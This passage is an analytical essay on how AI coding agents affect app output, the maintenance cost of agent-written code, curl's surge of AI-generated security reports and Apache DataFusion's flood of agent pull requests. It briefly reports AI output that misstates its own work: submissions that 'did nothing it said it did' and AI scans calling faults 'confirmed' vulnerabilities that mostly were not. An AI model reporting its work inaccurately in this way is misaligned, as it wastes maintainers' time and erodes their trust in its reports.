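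That last step goes too far, because the number of apps that find an audience can grow even as their share falls. In a month in early 2025 with 40,000 new iOS apps, 8,400 would have reached ten ratings if the share was 21%. If 14% of April 2026's 100,000 new apps do so, that is 14,000. The study ended too early to measure April's share, so this assumes that it stayed at the latest level. The 60,000 extra apps would then include 5,600 extra apps with some audience, or about one in eleven, compared with one in five before. At 20 ratings each, those 5,600 apps would add 112,000 ratings, which could easily go unnoticed in a monthly total that depends mostly on a few hits. The data are therefore consistent with a modest gain from better matching, but not with a large one.

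Ratings are also a rough measure of use, since many people open an app every week and never rate it. And because the study follows only new apps, it misses improvements to old ones. If a developer uses an agent to add offline maps to a hiking app from 2019, any resulting increase in use won't appear in the study's figures.

### Why the extra apps attract so little use

The new apps may be worse. To make something people want, a developer has to test the app on real users, fix what annoys them and try again, and agents help less with that than with writing code. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. The best evidence from elsewhere is an audit by Deng and colleagues, which found serious security faults in most of the AI-written web apps it covered. But users can't see a fault like a missing access check, so it would not make an app less popular.

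A well-made app can also fail to find an audience because few people want it. Suppose a developer has an idea for an app that would earn $2,000. If building it takes $10,000 worth of time, the developer drops it. If an agent cuts the cost to $500, the developer releases it, and it lowers the average audience per app even if it works well. Lower costs add projects that were not worth building before. This explanation fits the iOS numbers well, since most of the extra apps would attract almost nobody and a few would attract some people.

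Users' attention may also be scarce. People don't spend more hours on their phones because more apps exist, and the first page of search results doesn't get longer. If 100,000 apps compete for the places that 40,000 used to compete for, the average app gets less use even if all of them are as good as before. The Chrome data partly support this explanation, because downloads of new extensions were already falling before agents arrived, which suggests that weak demand can hold down use even without AI.

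A surge in AI-made products can have different effects in other markets. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of Amazon by Reimers and Waldfogel, in which language models tripled the number of new books between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but readers still gained from the long tail of less popular titles. In a marketplace for stock images, Goldberg and Lam found that supply expanded greatly and pushed out some existing sellers. Software hasn't followed the pattern of books. One reason may be that readers who finish a book want another, but people rarely need a second budgeting app if the first one works.

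Poor quality and limited attention both predict flat totals, but data on what people do after installing an app could distinguish them. If the new apps are poor, people who install them will soon delete them, whereas if the apps are merely hard to find, the few people who install them will keep them at the usual rate. Evidence that established apps were losing users to new ones would also point to competition for attention. Until someone measures these things, small ideas and scarce attention look like better explanations than poor quality, because they account for the additional apps that did find an audience.

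The study covers barely a year of agents, and a new app can take longer than that to spread, since its developer may need several rounds of user feedback to make it good. The results were similar with periods other than three months, but the data end too early to show how apps released in early 2026 do over the following two years. Some of the new apps may have been built to meet demand for AI features, so AI coding tools may not have caused all of the increase. The models have improved since the records end, so the number of new apps is probably higher now than it was in April.

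### Software for one person

People who make software only for their own use usually don't publish it in an app store. Publishing on Apple's store requires a paid developer account and a review by Apple, and Chrome lets people load their own extensions without publishing them. Personal tools therefore can't explain much of the rise in new iOS apps, but they could explain a good deal of the rise in repositories, since AI agents commonly keep their work in one.

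Suppose a choir secretary spends half an hour a week copying attendance from emails into a spreadsheet, then has an agent write a program to do it. The program works, and nobody touches the code again. It saves 26 hours a year, worth $520 at $20 an hour. A professional who took 20 hours at $150 an hour would have charged $3,000, so without the agent the program would not exist. Its value is $520 a year, although someone might record the $3,000 as the cost of the labour saved.

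This program looks like a failure on GitHub, with one author, no stars, no release and a handful of commits from a single evening. A business idea abandoned after one evening would leave the same record. This makes it hard to say how many of the new repositories people have abandoned, because an inactive project may be finished.

The available figures show that quiet repositories are normal. Most of the repositories that Koren and colleagues counted had never received a star, and most Claude Code adopters in the large GitHub study had no recent release in any of their projects. A project that never reaches a second release is therefore nothing new, nor is it a sign that AI wrote the code.

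Programs that agents write seem to have short periods of activity. Half of those that Deng and colleagues collected took about eight days or less to build. But their sample included only programs with public code, and people have less reason to publish a tool that only they will use, so it probably left out the most personal programs.

In GitHub's latest figures, among repositories created during the year, those with a configuration file for an agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub notes that this doesn't mean the file caused the difference. People who write instructions for an agent are probably planning to work on the project for a while. Because these are averages, a few very busy projects could also account for much of the gap.

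Unmeasured value of this kind is real, but it takes a great many tools to produce a large gain. If a million of the 24 million repositories created in a month were as useful as the choir secretary's program, they would save 26 million hours a year, the work of about 13,000 full-time employees. That is a worthwhile gain from one month's output, but it is small in a world economy with billions of workers. Personal tools would have to be much more common or much more useful than that to matter on a larger scale. Tools that people build for their teams at work are likelier to produce large gains, because each one can save time for dozens of colleagues. Neither the app stores nor public GitHub records cover such internal software.

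Personal tools also change the incentives to share software. Suppose a thousand choir secretaries each spend three hours building nearly the same program. One person could have written it for all of them in perhaps 40 hours, but each secretary would then have had to find it, decide whether to trust it and adapt it to a different email format, which could easily take three hours as well. When building a tool takes no longer than finding one, people have little reason to look for someone else's or to publish their own, and Koren and colleagues' model predicts that more projects will go unshared.

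## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

A team that merges code into a shared project has to maintain it, whereas the choir secretary can leave a finished program alone for years. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which maintenance makes up around 70% of the total cost of software. Using AI to write code therefore saves labour overall only if it adds less maintenance work than it saves in writing. Several research groups have tracked AI-written code after it was merged, and they disagree about whether it needs more maintenance, partly because they measure different things.

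### Agent and human lines in 182 projects

The most detailed comparison is Xia and Miller's *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (July 2026). They chose 182 active open-source projects, each with at least ten pull requests from agents and ten from people, and collected the commits merged between 1 May 2025 and 31 May 2026. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author name, email address or signature matched a known agent. The average project had about 170 agent commits and 1,860 human commits.

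They then tracked every line these commits added until someone changed or deleted it, for up to 13 months. For each changed line, they found the commit that changed it and classified that commit by purpose, using rules based on its message and files, and a language model for unclear cases. Suppose an agent adds 20 lines for the settings page in June. If a developer rewrites three of them in August because the time is an hour off, those three count as corrected. If another developer alters five more in October to add a feature, those five count as changed but not corrected.

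Overall, agents' lines changed at about the same rate as human lines in the same project. The estimated rate was 11% higher, with an interval from 15% lower to 45% higher. But agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (commits that undo earlier ones), and a 45% higher rate of bug fixes alone. Both intervals run from about 2% to just over 100% higher, so the true rates could be almost the same as for human lines or about double. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed only 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

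Automatic scans also found that, per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 14% more suspected security weaknesses than people's, and 51% more of the most severe kind.

Results varied enormously between projects, and Xia and Miller tested six characteristics that might explain the variation. Only the share of pull requests merged without review had a clear link. Each ten-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with agents' lines changing about 6% faster relative to human lines. This measure covers changes of every kind, and projects that skip review may be ones whose owners rewrite everything often. Together, the six characteristics explained only 6% of the variation. Xia and Miller also suggest that weak testing is linked to more upkeep, but in their table, projects that changed more test files had a higher upkeep burden, though the difference could be due to chance.

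Fixes also became more common as agents' code accumulated. When the share of a project's code written by agents was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a fix were about 8% higher. In a project where 20% of commits are fixes, that would mean a rise to about 21%. Commits by people showed the same pattern, so people were doing some of the extra fixing.

### Fewer changes, more fixes

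*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, May 2026) had found the opposite. It compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 popular projects, and followed them for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human ones. Over the whole period, developers made 181 bug-fix commits to the agents' files and 284 to the human ones. The most common change to an agent's file was a new feature.

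Few changes can mean that the code is good, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid changing code they find hard to understand, or that some files may be unused. The study is also limited to new files, whereas Xia and Miller included lines that agents add to existing files, where a change is more likely to clash with the code already there.

Counting fixes directly gives a result closer to Xia and Miller's. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one within 30 days. Two people judged a sample of the candidates, and a language model judged the rest. The model agreed with a human about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Of 2,012 merged pull requests from agents, 3.7% needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of 4,063 from people. Within the same projects, the odds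 of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The ranking of tools depends on the measure too. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) checked whether anyone had reverted a change to each pull request's most-changed file within 90 days of the merge. This happened after 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of those by Devin, an autonomous agent. But Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes, 5.5%, in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Kraishan's percentages are probably too high for every group, because they include reverts of other changes to the same file.

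Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the result. They took 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 projects and used 88 different methods to compare how long lines written by agents and by people lasted. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. The result for Devin depended on the method, partly because one pull request contained 42% of all Devin's lines. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, which was too few to detect a difference smaller than roughly threefold.

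They also re-ran an approximation of Xia and Miller's design on their own data. Again, the overall rate of change did not differ clearly between agents and people. But the result for corrective changes depended on how they sorted the commits. Agents' lines were corrected at a 32% lower rate than human lines when they used simple keyword rules, and at a 37% higher rate when they used labels from language models. Either difference could be due to chance. Keyword rules can, for example, mistake a commit that only tidies the code's style for a correction because its message begins with "fix:". Xia and Miller's own sorting method matched hand labels much better than these rules did, but they checked it on only 100 commits, which one of them had labelled. The 46% is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it still needs to be confirmed by a second study.

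### Warnings and technical debt

Code can also create extra work later even if it has no bugs. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but make future changes slower. Researchers usually estimate it with static analysis, in which a program checks source code for known bad patterns without executing it.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran such checks on 302,579 commits that carried an AI tool's signature, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They checked each changed file before and after the commit and attributed new problems on the changed lines to the AI. They found 484,366 new problems, and 22.7% of those they could trace were still in the latest version of the code.

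The problems are less serious than those figures suggest. Code smells, which are signs of untidy code such as an unused variable, made up 89.3% of them, and a program can run well with thousands of smells. The same commits removed slightly more smells (439,817) than they added (432,748). About nine commits in ten added no detectable problem. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 reported problems by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm.

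The remaining tenth of the problems were more serious. About 6% of all the problems were errors that could make a program fail, such as using an undefined variable. In one widely used project, such an error lasted 42 days before a maintainer fixed it. Another 5% were possible security weaknesses, and the AI commits added about one and a half times as many of these as they removed. The study didn't include a human comparison group, so its results can't show that people would have done better.

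*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects. It identified adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, which the comparison projects never added. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both stayed high.

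Much of that increase came from the projects having more code. After allowing for size, He and colleagues found no significant increase in warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. They argue that this technical debt slowed later work. But by their estimates, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the boost from Cursor, so debt can explain only part of the lost speed. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing the Cursor configuration, which supports that explanation.

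### What distorts the comparisons

Developers choose which jobs to give an agent, so agents' code may need less upkeep because the tasks were simpler. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by Rahman and Shihab, found that bug fixes made up 41% of supervised agents' pull requests and 35% of people's. When it compared only pull requests of the same type in the same project, supervised agents' lines still changed at a 23% lower rate than human lines. But two bug fixes can differ greatly in difficulty, and if people keep the harder ones for themselves, the comparison will make agents' code look better than it is.

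Unmarked AI code counts as human, so if AI code needs more fixing, some of those fixes will be counted in the human group and the measured gap will be too small. This is why Liu and colleagues did not attempt a human comparison. The same problem affects He and colleagues' study, since their comparison projects may have been using Copilot or ChatGPT. Their 42% therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included some AI.

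The models studied are also old. Sawada, Takerngsaksiri, Kraishan and Rahman studied agents' pull requests from mid-2025 or earlier, before Opus 4.5 was released. Xia and Miller's records run to May 2026 but don't separate code by model. Newer models probably make fewer simple errors, such as undefined variables. It is harder to guess whether they make fewer mistakes that only someone who knows the project would catch, and developers now trust them with bigger changes.

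### Agents as maintainers

If agents can also fix and update the code, extra bug fixes need not take people much time. So far, people have done most of this work. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, or 83.7% if commits naming an agent as co-author count as the agent's. Sawada and colleagues found 83%.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that agents made 69.6% of the repairs to their own pull requests. That figure covers only verified fixes in the first 30 days, while the other figures cover every kind of change over months. Some quick follow-ups also look more like completing the original work than maintaining it. Devin typically returned to its own code within three days, and 14 of 20 such returns sampled continued the original work.

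Agents' share of the work may be growing. In Xia and Miller's more recent data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written. But the projects in that data were chosen for their sustained use of agents, so the figure is probably higher than for open source as a whole.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested how well agents maintain their own code. They built 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from its own, and hidden tests checked the results. In one sequence, an agent's first change split its input into lines incorrectly. The agent then made the second change correctly when it started from the developers' code, but failed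 when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic.

Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The gap widened to 14 points when all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting versions already failed some of those tests. The disadvantage disappeared where the agents' code passed them all and the next task was not already solved, with agents doing 2.7 points better from their own code (interval −0.5 to +6.1).

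Pan and colleagues conclude that agents are held back mainly by faults they have already left in the code, not by the way they write it. This is encouraging because good tests can catch such faults, whereas a badly organised program is much harder to repair. But the typical project in the experiment had only about 1,700 lines, and each sequence had three small changes. Problems from poor organisation would show up mainly in larger programs after years of changes. Clean code also seems to help agents. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports improvements on individual tasks in a small controlled experiment, but does not establish whether they add up over a program's life.

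### The cost over a feature's life

Suppose a feature needs 40 hours of human work over its life. The hours are invented, but they are based on Boehm's 70% for maintenance and the estimate by Rahman and colleagues that about one change in four fixes a defect. An agent cuts writing from ten hours to two, adds an hour of review, and increases bug fixing by 45%, the figure from Xia and Miller.

| Human hours | Written by hand | Written by an agent |
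|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10 | 2 |
| Review | 2 | 3 |
| Bug fixes | 7 | 10.2 |
| Other upkeep | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 40 | 36.2 |

Writing time falls by 80%, but total labour falls by less than 10%. The agent saves seven hours before the merge, and a 25% increase in total upkeep would cancel that saving. Xia and Miller's interval for changes of every kind runs from 15% fewer to 45% more. If upkeep hours are proportional to the number of changes, the agent-written feature could take from 29 to 46 hours. This evidence does not establish whether it takes less labour than the handwritten one.

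If the team builds a second feature because agents write code faster, the two agent-written features together take ten hours to write and review, which is less than one feature written by hand. They then need about 62 hours of upkeep, compared with 28 for the handwritten feature. Whether the second feature is worth the extra upkeep depends on how much people want it.

If agents also take over half of the upkeep, including half of the bug fixing, the agent-written feature needs about 21 hours of human work. But agents can maintain handwritten code too, which would reduce the human work on the handwritten feature from 40 hours to 26. In this example, using agents only for half the maintenance would save 14 hours, while using them only to write the code would save four.

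## curl and the flood of security reports

Much software maintenance begins when somebody reports a fault, and AI has made reports as easy to produce as code. The curl project has documented the effects unusually well. curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations, in devices including phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for almost thirty years and has worked on it full time since 2019. In 2025 its security team had seven members, and he wrote that the other members might have only three hours a week for curl.

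Stenberg publishes the project's figures on his blog and in weekly emails. In 2025 false reports wore the team down. In 2026 the reports became much more accurate, and the workload grew.

### How cheap text broke a bug bounty

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws in a program, which gives the maintainers time to publish a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. curl began its bounty in April 2019 through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. An outside fund later took over the payments, which were roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high.

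The project received 477 reports in the first five and a half years. About 15% described a real vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and 19% described an ordinary bug. The other 65% described neither. Stenberg still called the bounty a success, because the team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes. Long, well-argued reports of flaws that didn't exist took more work, because the team had to study the code and the rules of the network protocol, try to reproduce the fault and argue with the sender.

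Few people used to write such a report unless they had found something, because it took effort. A chatbot can now produce one in minutes. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The project had received eight in the previous week.

The bounty made these reports worth sending. Suppose someone spends ten minutes generating each report, and one in fifty happens to earn the lowest reward, $500. That person makes $500 for a little over eight hours' work, while the team spends at least 75 hours on the same fifty reports. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send invalid reports, but they can open a new account.

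The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from two of Stenberg's weekly emails, *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025* and *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, and those for 2026 come from his blog. Maintainers use "AI slop" to mean low-value AI-generated contributions that take more effort to review than they are worth.

| Year | Reports | Judged to be AI slop | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
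| 2024 | 86 | 6 | almost 13% |
| 2025 | 181 | 28 of the first 140 (20%) | under 6% of the first 140 |
| 2026 | more than one a day by May | almost none since spring | 15–16% in April |

The reports labelled as slop explain only part of the decline in 2025. Even without them, the share of reports confirmed would have fallen from about 14% to about 7%. Stenberg says he counts slop conservatively, and he suspects that AI misled many of the other senders too.

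Bounties can't be the whole explanation either. HackerOne told him that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no real increase in reports over the same year. He still thought the rewards were a big part of the problem, but he couldn't say why curl was hit harder than the others. As of January 2026, curl had avoided the flood of unwanted code contributions that other projects faced, because about 200 automatic checks test each pull request before anyone has to read it, whereas a report written in prose has to go straight to a person.

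curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026, after rewards of more than $100,000 and 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg preferred this to charging people a fee to submit a report, which would have created more administration and put off some people with genuine findings. The team also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports fell sharply in February, but because both changes came at once, he couldn't tell which had caused the drop. GitHub's system turned out to lack things the team needed, such as a way to exchange private notes about a report, and on 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

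### Accurate reports, exaggerated severity

The reports improved from March onwards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, although curl no longer paid for them, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had recovered to its 2024 level or slightly above. He asked on social media whether others saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did.

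An informal poll attracts people with complaints, but better models are a more likely cause of a change across so many projects than curl's decision about rewards. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

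During 2026 nearly 60% of curl's security reports identified a real fault, compared with 35% in the bounty's early years. That includes confirmed vulnerabilities and the roughly 43% of reports that turned out to be ordinary bugs. AI tools are much worse at judging how serious a fault is than at finding one. In May someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, scanned curl and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, though he thought all modern AI tools were far better at finding flaws than earlier code analysers. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

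A larger scan followed when curl's maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not faults. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. In all, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real fault, but only one in nine described a vulnerability. That share was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

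Stenberg says AI tools tend to find faults that no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways nobody would in practice. But in September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a serious one, the first flaw in curl that the team had rated "high" since 2023. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it, along with 21 lesser vulnerabilities. That discovery is stronger evidence of what the tools can do than the May scan on which Stenberg had based his scepticism.

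### What a correct report costs the team

The team can close a false report once it has refuted it, but a correct report leads to more work. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, lists the steps: confirm the flaw, judge its severity, write a fix, work out which version introduced the flaw, write a public advisory, and discuss all of this with the person who found it. By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024. On one day that month the team received 18, as many as it had once received in two months, according to Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*.

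He had already been working 50-hour weeks. Now he was also spending nearly all his days on reports, and for the first time his wife raised concerns about his hours. The team could have let the reports pile up, but it felt responsible for software installed on billions of devices. According to *A curl 2025 review* (Stenberg, 2025), curl published nine vulnerabilities in all of 2025. By November 2026, it had confirmed 81 for the year.

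In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote in August that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work the reports had crowded out. They reviewed pull requests that had been waiting, improved the documentation and worked on neglected parts of the code. No emergency came to light during the pause, though he could not yet rule out that someone had exploited a flaw in that time.

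Customers with a support contract kept full service throughout the July pause, which gave worried companies that rely on curl a reason to buy one, but none did. Stenberg had asked for this kind of funding in May, so that the project could pay more developers to share the work.

Minor flaws are hard for the curl team to ignore, because if it refused to catalogue genuine but trivial vulnerabilities, someone else would. Security staff at companies around the world check their systems against a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whose entries are known as CVEs. curl assigns its own CVEs, but a reporter who disagrees with its decision can appeal. One did so in February over a bug the team had already fixed and did not consider a security problem. MITRE, the organisation that handled the appeal, asked curl three times to explain its reasoning before ruling in curl's favour in late June.

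The team responded by asking people, from 26 October, to report flaws of low and medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent reports fall into those categories. The team accepts that attackers can read the reports and that some flaws will be public for weeks before a release fixes them. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but saw no way around it. The change shifts some of the burden of the flood from the maintainers to curl's users.

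AI could in principle replace curl instead of reporting its faults. This autumn someone used agents to rewrite it in Rust, a programming language that prevents some common kinds of security flaw, reportedly for $8,600. The agents turned 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 in a little over three weeks. The copy lacks the more than 200 bug fixes that curl's own developers made in that time. Stenberg estimates that Rust would have prevented only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities, so the copy's owner would face most of the same reports.

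### More flaws found than fixed

The flood extends well beyond curl. In April Stenberg expected many other projects to see the same surge in vulnerabilities, and he thought some would struggle with the backlog unless they gained maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, reports that the company had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by early November. That was about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, which implies a total of roughly 90,000. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442.

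Fixes have not kept pace, at least for the flaws that Anthropic finds. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. Anthropic lists the findings from its own scans of open-source projects in a public ledger. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings there in early November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), a further 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers.

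Comparing 217 with 37,966 makes maintainers look slower than they are, because most of those findings are suspected flaws that maintainers have apparently not been told about. A month before the review came out, Anthropic explained that it had over 29,000 candidates but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, and it called human checking its bottleneck. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 reported flaws, which is still low, though some of the reports were only weeks old.

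Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's figures and concluded that some of the criticism holds and some comes from a misreading. The ledger also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so it doesn't give the project's total number of fixes.

Anthropic offers help through OSS Scanner, which runs free, regular scans of projects that join. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, reports that the findings come with proposed fixes. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves maintainers to check the findings, and points out that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published by then as not being vulnerabilities. Most of the 19 were still real bugs, so the reports were useful, but VulnCheck is right that maintainers do the checking. Stenberg filed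 the 45 reports one by one over several days to soften the effect on his colleagues, and the team then worked hard to sort them. A few of the proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

By the time Stenberg described the scan, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 faults. They can work that fast because some maintainers are paid to work on curl full time and the project has thousands of automatic tests to catch bad fixes. A project with one volunteer and few tests would take far longer to deal with the same email. Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

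A published fix protects users only once they install it. Anthropic notes that the fixes in its ledger may not have reached many users, and Black Duck's audits found components several years out of date in most commercial programs. Staff at a large US power company recently asked curl's developers to update an old copy of the library on one of the company's Windows computers. The developers couldn't help, because another company's application had installed it and only that company could safely replace it.

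## Apache DataFusion and the flood of pull requests

Automatic checks spared curl a flood of unwanted code, but Apache DataFusion received so many pull requests in autumn 2026 that on some days its automatic tests took more than seven hours to start. DataFusion is an open-source query engine, the part of a database that works out how to answer a question from stored data. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, describes the flood in two posts, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (October 2026) and *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (December 2026).

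DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had opened over 500 pull requests. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review. He also thinks most of the senders meant well, since asking an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects doesn't sound harmful.

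### Effort as a sign of commitment

Before coding agents, anyone who wanted to change DataFusion had to learn how it worked, learn Rust and follow the project's procedures. A maintainer could therefore assume, before reading a change, that its author had spent hours on it and would probably answer questions about it. Lamb felt that the project owed such people a review. He even put newcomers first, because DataFusion needed more programmers and some of those he helped would stay. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026), who sits on the steering council of the widely used web framework Django, calls the effort once needed to contribute a "natural gating mechanism".

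An agent can turn a one-sentence prompt into a long change with tests and a detailed description, so a finished-looking pull request no longer shows that its author understands it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, describing some AI-assisted submissions as "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did".

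The conversation during review also became less useful. Lamb often got replies to his comments within minutes that looked like unedited AI output. He can work with an agent himself, so sending comments to one through a stranger only adds a step. One mentor of new contributors told a mailing list that patches used to show where a beginner was confused, and that AI now covers up those gaps. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, quote the message. (A DDoS attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working.)

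### When a review is worth the time

Reviewing a pull request pays off for the maintainers if

chance that it is useful × hours it saves them > hours the review takes

In an invented example, a useful pull request saves the maintainers five hours, and reviewing any pull request takes one hour. If 40% of pull requests are useful, the average review saves two hours, a net gain of one hour. If 10% are useful, it saves half an hour, a net loss of half an hour. Reviewing breaks even when 20% are useful.

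The share can fall this far even if good contributors send as many useful pull requests as before. If newcomers open ten pull requests a month, four of them useful, and then 30 useless ones are added, the useful share falls from 40% to 10%. The maintainers could also look at each pull request for five minutes before deciding whether to review it. Assume this check rejects 30 of the 36 useless ones and, by mistake, one of the four useful ones.

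| Situation | Hours spent | Hours saved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pull requests, review all | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 40 pull requests, review all | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 40 pull requests, quick check first | 12.3 | 15 | +2.7 |
| 40 pull requests, review none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quick check turns the loss into a small gain, but the project misses out on a useful change, and the contributor gets a rejection they didn't deserve.

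AI also lowers the value of outsiders' code. If a maintainer with an agent could write the same change in two hours, a useful pull request saves only two hours, and the break-even point rises from 20% to 50%. Even the ten pull requests from before the flood would then take two hours more than they saved. Outsiders can still know about problems that the maintainers haven't met. This fits Lamb's new order of priority, which puts people who use the software first, followed by previous contributors, pull requests that another contributor has already approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record on other projects.

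### What DataFusion changed

After a community discussion, the project limited people without write access (permission to change the code directly) to three open pull requests each, not counting drafts. It also added a rule asking agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. A script now helps maintainers label "Prolific Authors", who are probably putting little effort into each change. Maintainers close these authors' pull requests much more readily when nobody answers a review comment or the answer is clearly an agent's.

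They also moved the automatic tests, which used to run on computing capacity that DataFusion shares with the Apache Software Foundation's other projects. Each contributor's tests now run in that contributor's own copy of the project and use their own GitHub allowance. The wait for tests on the main project fell from hours to minutes. This change had the clearest result of them all, and it didn't require anyone to judge whether a pull request was slop.

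Lamb has also become more demanding in review. In one case he asked the author to read the code's comments and rewrite them in their own words, and after a few rounds the change had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another pull request shrank from over 1,200 changed lines to 191. Several authors sent separate patches for subqueries (queries inside other queries), each of which fixed one case but caused wrong answers in others. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are working on a general design.

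These examples show that firm review improves what the project merges, but it also takes more of the maintainers' time. The backlog was still growing in December, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change. He doesn't estimate how large it would have become without the new rules, so we can't tell from his account how much they helped. The flood of pull requests had already slowed other work. Long-standing contributors sometimes waited weeks for a review, and two larger projects, one to combine tables in a better order and the other to skip unneeded data when reading files, made less progress than he wanted.

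### How common slop is

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) counted the pull requests that maintainers had called slop. Maintainers often rename or label such pull requests, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for titles and labels containing "slop" or a similar term. They removed 173 false matches and kept 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

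Maintainers flagged 13 pull requests opened in September 2025 and 62 opened in January 2026. The number peaked at 342 in May and was 327 in June and 335 in July, when the records end. Some of the rise may be because more maintainers started using the word "slop". Transformers, an AI library, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, together account for 42% of the total. Half of the affected projects had fewer than five flagged pull requests.

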